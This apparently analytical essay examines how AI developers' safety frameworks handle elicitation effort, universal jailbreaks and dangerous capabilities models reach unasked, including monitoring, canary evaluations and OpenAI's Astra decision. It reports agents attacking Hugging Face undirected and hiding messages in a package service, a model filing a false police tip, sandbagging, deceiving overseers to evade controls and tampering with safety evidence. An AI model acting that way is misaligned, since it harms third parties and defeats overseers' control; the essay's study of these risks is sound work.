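Most elicitation clauses describe an attacker as one person or group. But after release, thousands of people may look for ways around a model's limits, and whoever succeeds can share the method. Suppose each hour of searching has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a dangerous prompt. Five testers working eight hours a day for the code's 20 business days would search for 800 hours and have about a 15% chance of finding one. If 10,000 users later spend an hour each, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 86%.

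Testers are usually more skilled than users. If each of their hours were worth five of a user's, their chance would rise to about 55%, still well below the users' combined 86%. The users' chance might also be lower than 86% if most of them tried the same few ideas. But testing thorough enough to match any one user may be far too little to match all of them together.

Some developers do consider large groups of users. In its history of changes, Anthropic explains that its main worry about known weapons was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. It also compares its testers with a group, since it aims for them to outperform its bug bounty participants. Success would be good evidence about people who report their findings for payment, but weaker evidence about criminals, who keep their methods secret.

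The European Commission's code lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the possible sources of risk. However, its elicitation clause requires developers to match only the actors' elicitation capabilities, and doesn't specify whether that means each actor's abilities or those of all actors combined. The combined reading makes more sense for prompts that people can copy.

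### Why developers avoid fixed numbers

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set numerical requirements, including using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between tested models and the danger level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with general requirements to match the expected efforts of adversaries and to make informal forecasts of future improvements. According to Anthropic, specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and the science of evaluation isn't mature enough to determine exactly how large a buffer should be.

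This is a strong objection to a fixed buffer, because AISI's results with larger token budgets suggest that the right margin changes between generations of models. It is a weaker objection to a minimum level of effort. If the compute for a model cost $500 million, the 1% rule would have meant using about $5 million of compute for elicitation. That is far more than the roughly $65,000 of computing time used in the search that found ten flaws in a web browser, though a government could spend more. The 1% figure might become outdated, but a company can update it, and until then everyone knows what the company has promised.

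Anthropic's second reason for loosening its policy is that if one careful developer stops to add safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies may set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This helps explain why the 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for everyone. But this reasoning is mainly an argument against promising to pause, because testing a model thoroughly costs much less than withholding it, although a company that finds a dangerous capability may then feel obliged to take expensive action.

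Google replies that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk. SaferAI's researchers partly agree, writing that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculate that a company would score 54% overall if it matched the best commitment any of its peers has already made on each point, while the median score is 18%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from missing commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

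The developers' objections apply mostly to numbers fixed in advance. They don't explain why a company couldn't publish, after each test, how many people took part, how long they worked, how many attempts and tokens they used, and what access they had. Anthropic already plans to describe its evaluations in regular risk reports and, in some cases, to show outside reviewers a version with almost nothing removed. If such a report stated that six testers had spent 20 days on a model with 50 million tokens per attempt, readers could judge whether a criminal gang would be likely to do more.

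## How safety frameworks treat capabilities a model reaches alone

Developers testing for misuse can match their effort to the skill and budget of a likely attacker. That doesn't work for Larch 2, which found an attack while working on a faster program for a programmer. Nobody wanted the attack, so the testers have no attacker to match. Frameworks therefore need another standard to measure models against, and they need to apply it earlier, because a model can cause harm by itself before any outsider has access to it.

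### How little direction the model needs

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". A related category, autonomous replication and adaptation, covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, breaking the law on a scale that causes severe harm. It applies whether the model does this "when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". It makes sense to test for both cases together because they take the same skills. But spreading is misuse only if someone, such as a thief, tells the model to do it, so a developer that found the capability would still have to work out whether to expect misuse or a model that spreads unasked.

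OpenAI's framework sets no capability threshold for long-range autonomy or for autonomous replication and adaptation. Both used to belong to a tracked category called model autonomy, but in April 2025 OpenAI made them "research categories" because their threat models were not mature enough. Anthropic had made a similar change in October 2024, turning its replication threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Fifteen months after OpenAI's change, its own agents, which people had told to hack, attacked Hugging Face without anyone directing the attack. This came close to OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy.

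Long-range autonomy still has some effect under OpenAI's framework. If a model reaches a High or Critical threshold in a tracked category such as hacking, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment. However, OpenAI designs the tests for these thresholds to match "threat actors attempting to misuse the model". A model that writes poor attack code for testers but good attack code during a long job could be rated below the threshold, so the report might never be required. OpenAI plans to overcome sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. This helps if testers suspect that the model is underperforming, but less if the ability appears only after months of work in a setting that no test reproduces.

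OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet California's law and the European Commission's code. A model can reach the framework's top hacking tier by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target "given only a high-level desired goal". That condition limits how much a person may contribute. Larch 1 would not qualify based on its response to the expert's three-part prompt, but a model that needed only the teenager's one-line request might. The test still assumes that someone wants an attack, so it is little help with the case of the programmer who doesn't want one.

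The tiers for loss of control vary the human contribution more systematically. In the first, a model shows basic awareness of its situation "when elicited" and deceives people only in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios". In the second, it can reliably evade detection, for example by exploiting gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". The third describes a model that avoids detection throughout long plans, with no mention of a prompt or an incentive. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. From one tier to the next, the model both becomes more skilled and needs less encouragement, so a clumsy model that often deceives people unprompted doesn't fit any tier.

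California's SB 53 lists harmful conduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision among its catastrophic risks. The conduct must be a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This covers both an agent that hacks a bank unasked and one that a criminal launches and leaves running overnight. The law separates elicited from unelicited behaviour more clearly in its incident-reporting rules. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

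### What the model could do if it aimed at harm

Anthropic's framework addresses the problem with a sabotage threshold, which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". An employee might direct the system toward sabotage on purpose, or a mistake in training might do so by accident.

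This is a conditional of the kind that Chisholm criticised, but Anthropic uses it only to decide when a developer must argue that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first the argument may rest mostly on the systems' limited capabilities. Later it will probably also need monitoring, restrictions on the systems' access, and evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage.

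The threshold depends partly on what a model can access, so the same model may meet it in one job but not in another. A model that writes the training code for its successor could do lasting damage that it couldn't do as a recipe assistant. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mainly inside AI companies at first, where a model could also tamper with the evidence people use to judge its safety.

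Google added a level for stealth and situational awareness in April 2026. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the deployment. A model reaches the level when Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model internally.

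Google can still accept a model at this level without effective safeguards if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the necessary propensities. It makes no such exception for misuse, where the attacker supplies the intent and a model's good propensities protect people only as long as nobody can jailbreak it. The exception is reasonable in principle, but Google does not define "very unlikely" with a rate or a number of test runs.

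### Whether frameworks need a standard for self-elicitation

A model elicits a capability from itself when it supplies the steps that a person would otherwise have to prompt. None of these documents states how much self-elicitation a developer should assume. A standard might require testers to run a fixed number of trials, each giving the model a plain task, the finished product's tools, 50 million tokens and no hints.

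The European Commission's code partly addresses this. It requires tests to match the context in which people are expected to use the model, for example by using equivalent scaffolds and tools, and to minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers. A company that plans to sell a coding agent would therefore have to test it as a coding agent. But a tester could give Larch 2 exactly the right tools and still type in the expert's prompt, and that test would not show what the model does when someone asks for a faster program.

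The best argument against a separate standard for capabilities a model reaches alone is that developers can measure behaviour directly. When OpenAI replays old conversations with a new model, the results already reflect any prompting the model does for itself. A developer that measures how often harm occurs doesn't need separate estimates of how often the model reaches a capability and how often it then acts harmfully. A fixed standard might also become outdated as models learn to work for longer and to coordinate with copies of themselves.

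For AI research, Google also counts its own progress as evidence of a model's capability, alongside tests. A model reaches the first of Google's two research thresholds when Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google argues that its progress can count as evidence because no other group is likely to put significantly more effort into AI research. In effect, its whole research staff tries to elicit the capability every working day. This argument is convincing for research because Google wants the capability and will notice if it gets it. There is no comparable record for sabotage, because few people at Google spend their working days trying to get its models to undermine their own training.

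But behaviour is hard to measure when it is rare, and a model may behave differently once customers give it new tools. Developers then fall back on claims about capability, which depend on how much help the testers gave. In the earlier example, Larch 2 worked out and used an attack in 18% of ordinary runs. A developer that made ten ordinary runs would have a

$$0.82^{10} \approx 14\%$$

chance of seeing nothing, and might conclude that the model couldn't attack anything on its own. Another developer that typed the expert's prompt once would very probably see a working attack.

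Developers could avoid most of this confusion without agreeing on a fixed amount of self-elicitation. They could repeat each dangerous task with less and less help, as in the comparison of Larch 1 and Larch 2, and publish the success rate at each step. This would take little extra work for short tasks, and readers could see whether a low score came from a weak model or an uninformative request. For tasks that take months, developers would still have to rely on wide safety margins and on what they observe in use.

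### Different safeguards for users and models

OpenAI lists separate arguments that a developer can make about a malicious user and a misaligned model. For a malicious user, the developer can argue that the person can't elicit the capability because the model reliably refuses, that monitoring will catch the person in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Refusals and access limits give little protection when the model acts unasked. Larch 2 received no harmful request that it could have refused, and the programmer at the web-hosting firm would have passed any identity check.

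OpenAI's first possible argument for safety against a misaligned model is that the model lacks autonomous capability. If the model has that capability, the developer can argue that it has good values, that it follows even vague instructions and those instructions rule out severe harm, that oversight will stop harmful actions, or that the system gives it no way to carry them out. The argument about instructions looks weak after the false police tip, because Anthropic's list of forbidden actions didn't include the one the model took.

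Two of OpenAI's suggested tests don't require knowing how much capability a model would elicit from itself. In one, testers train an agent to be as adversarial as they like, or play the agent themselves, and see whether the monitoring catches them. If it reliably does, it matters less how the real model might arrive at a harmful plan. But human testers may not think of everything a model would. For example, the agents at Hugging Face turned a package service into a message board, which would be an unusual idea for a person who has easier ways to communicate.

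In the other, called a canary evaluation, the model tries to bypass a simpler, weaker version of the company's security controls. If it fails, the real controls can probably stop it too, with some margin. This resembles the safety margin for attackers, except that the developer varies the strength of the controls instead of estimating the attacker's skill. Sandbagging would invalidate the test, because it works only if the model makes a serious attempt.

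Google points out that security measures meant to stop outsiders from stealing a model's parameters also help protect against the model copying itself out.

### When each risk begins

An attacker usually needs access to a model, so most misuse risk begins when a developer releases it. Thieves and employees can get access before then, so frameworks call for security measures earlier. A model acting on its own needs only tools and a task, and it has both during training and testing, so this risk can begin before release.

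Suppose a developer runs a model as an agent 2 million times before anyone outside the company can use it. At one harmful event per 10 million runs, the expected number of events is 0.2. But a model in training lacks the prompts and software that restrain it in a finished product, and OpenAI found that these could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold in its hacking test. If the rate of harmful events before release is 100 times as high, the expected number rises to 20.

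Safety frameworks vary in how much they distinguish between the two kinds of capability. The table shows when each company requires safeguards or, in Anthropic's case, must publish a new risk analysis.

| | Misuse | The model's own actions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High capability | External deployment | Large-scale internal deployment, for hacking capability |
| OpenAI, Critical capability | Development | Development |
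| Google | External deployment | External deployment and high-risk internal deployment |
| Anthropic, new risk analysis | Public deployment of a significantly more capable model | The same, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risk |

Google defines high-risk internal deployments as uses by its own staff that could enable a severe threat, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. It considers the risk of misuse by employees small enough for background checks and access restrictions to handle. A trusted engineer is unlikely to order an attack, but an agent could still make one on its own, so it makes sense to treat the two risks separately.

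However, Google doesn't require these safeguards for "further development", the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. It says it applies protections during training where appropriate, which leaves more to its judgement. Google requires its main capability assessment only before the first external deployment. A model could therefore spend weeks automating research inside the company before Google completes the assessment that shows whether the model needs safeguards, although Google may also test earlier versions.

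Anthropic's reporting rules follow the same logic as Google's safeguards. A model used internally can require a new analysis because of misalignment or automated research, but not because of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's regular risk reports must also cover any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Thirty days is a short time for publishing an analysis, but it is far longer than the hours the agents needed at Hugging Face.

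Testing a model for misuse can create risks from capabilities the model reaches on its own, as the Hugging Face incident showed. A framework that treats tests only as a source of evidence will miss these risks.

### OpenAI's decision about Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply these rules to Astra, a model still in development. On August 7, the company reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that recent tests and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out Critical hacking capability. It therefore paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

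OpenAI's monitoring had previously concentrated on frontier training runs and internal deployments, so some training and other tool use went unmonitored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A response within an hour would have been quick enough to interrupt most of the attack on Hugging Face, but a model can publish a malicious package or submit a form in seconds. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors.

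By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also built an attack that, once a browser opened a file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

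This evidence shows what Astra can do when someone asks for an attack. To assess the risk of unauthorised action, OpenAI needed evidence about how Astra behaves. It took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face incident and added tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

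These are large improvements, and they show that a model can become more capable and better behaved at the same time. But a limited number of tests without failures can't establish that the failure rate is very low. The tests also reproduce a failure OpenAI already knew about, and Astra's next failure may look different. OpenAI therefore also kept a monitor in its products that can stop Astra's unauthorised actions, though it hopes future models will never trigger one.

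The decision also exposed a gap in the Preparedness Framework, which had never defined a Critical standard for safeguards. OpenAI had committed to halting further development if a model reached Critical capability, until it had specified safeguards that would meet that standard. It had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but on August 18 it was still planning the revision. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back its largest planned run until August 28, when new safety and security requirements were in place. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. The large run had already restarted when OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold. Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on whether the new requirements amount to a Critical standard.

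OpenAI's later publications focus more on rules for training. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as a goal it can't yet fully reach. It was still working on a framework to make these practices official. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, sets out sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

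### Anthropic's decision about AI research

A developer crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. Neither condition depends on what a model does unasked.

For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress. The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve by a factor of three in a normal year, or nine in total. A year at double the rate would then bring an improvement of

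$$9^2 = 81.$$

This is a demanding standard. If AI doubled the rate of progress in algorithms but left the growth in computing power unchanged, the total would be $3^2 \times 3 = 27$, which is only one and a half years' normal progress. Even that would probably require researchers' productivity to more than double, since they would still have to wait for experiments.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold requires AI to raise the overall rate of progress, not merely keep it from falling. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI tools kept it at the old rate, AI would have doubled the rate it would otherwise have been. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because nothing would suggest that progress was about to accelerate out of control.

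On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used internal data provided by Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

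The two statements are compatible because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns capabilities as a whole. If progress on open-ended tasks had sped up by only 20%, and the two kinds of task counted equally, the overall rate would have risen by 60%, so Anthropic could expect a doubling without having observed one.

A threshold that includes expectations gives earlier warning than one that relies only on observed progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement can be met when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024 (for example, four weeks) and this pace continues for several months. If "several" means three, about three generations of models would appear before the company had confirmed the acceleration. OpenAI therefore pairs this with an earlier sign, a research agent that outperforms human scientists. However, a company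 that relies on expectations can easily expect too little. METR concluded that Anthropic's risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which is a good reason to have outsiders check such judgements.

Outsiders can only partly check this assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version, saying it could help other developers move faster. Under its own policy, Anthropic must now obtain at least one full external review whenever a risk report covers a model above the threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk.

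Faster research makes evidence about the models' propensities more important and harder to trust. It doesn't show that the models would sabotage anything, since people are still directing much of the work. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this level argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe autonomously. It also warns that AI systems may by then do much of the analysis behind that argument, so the developer has to consider whether they have manipulated the evidence.
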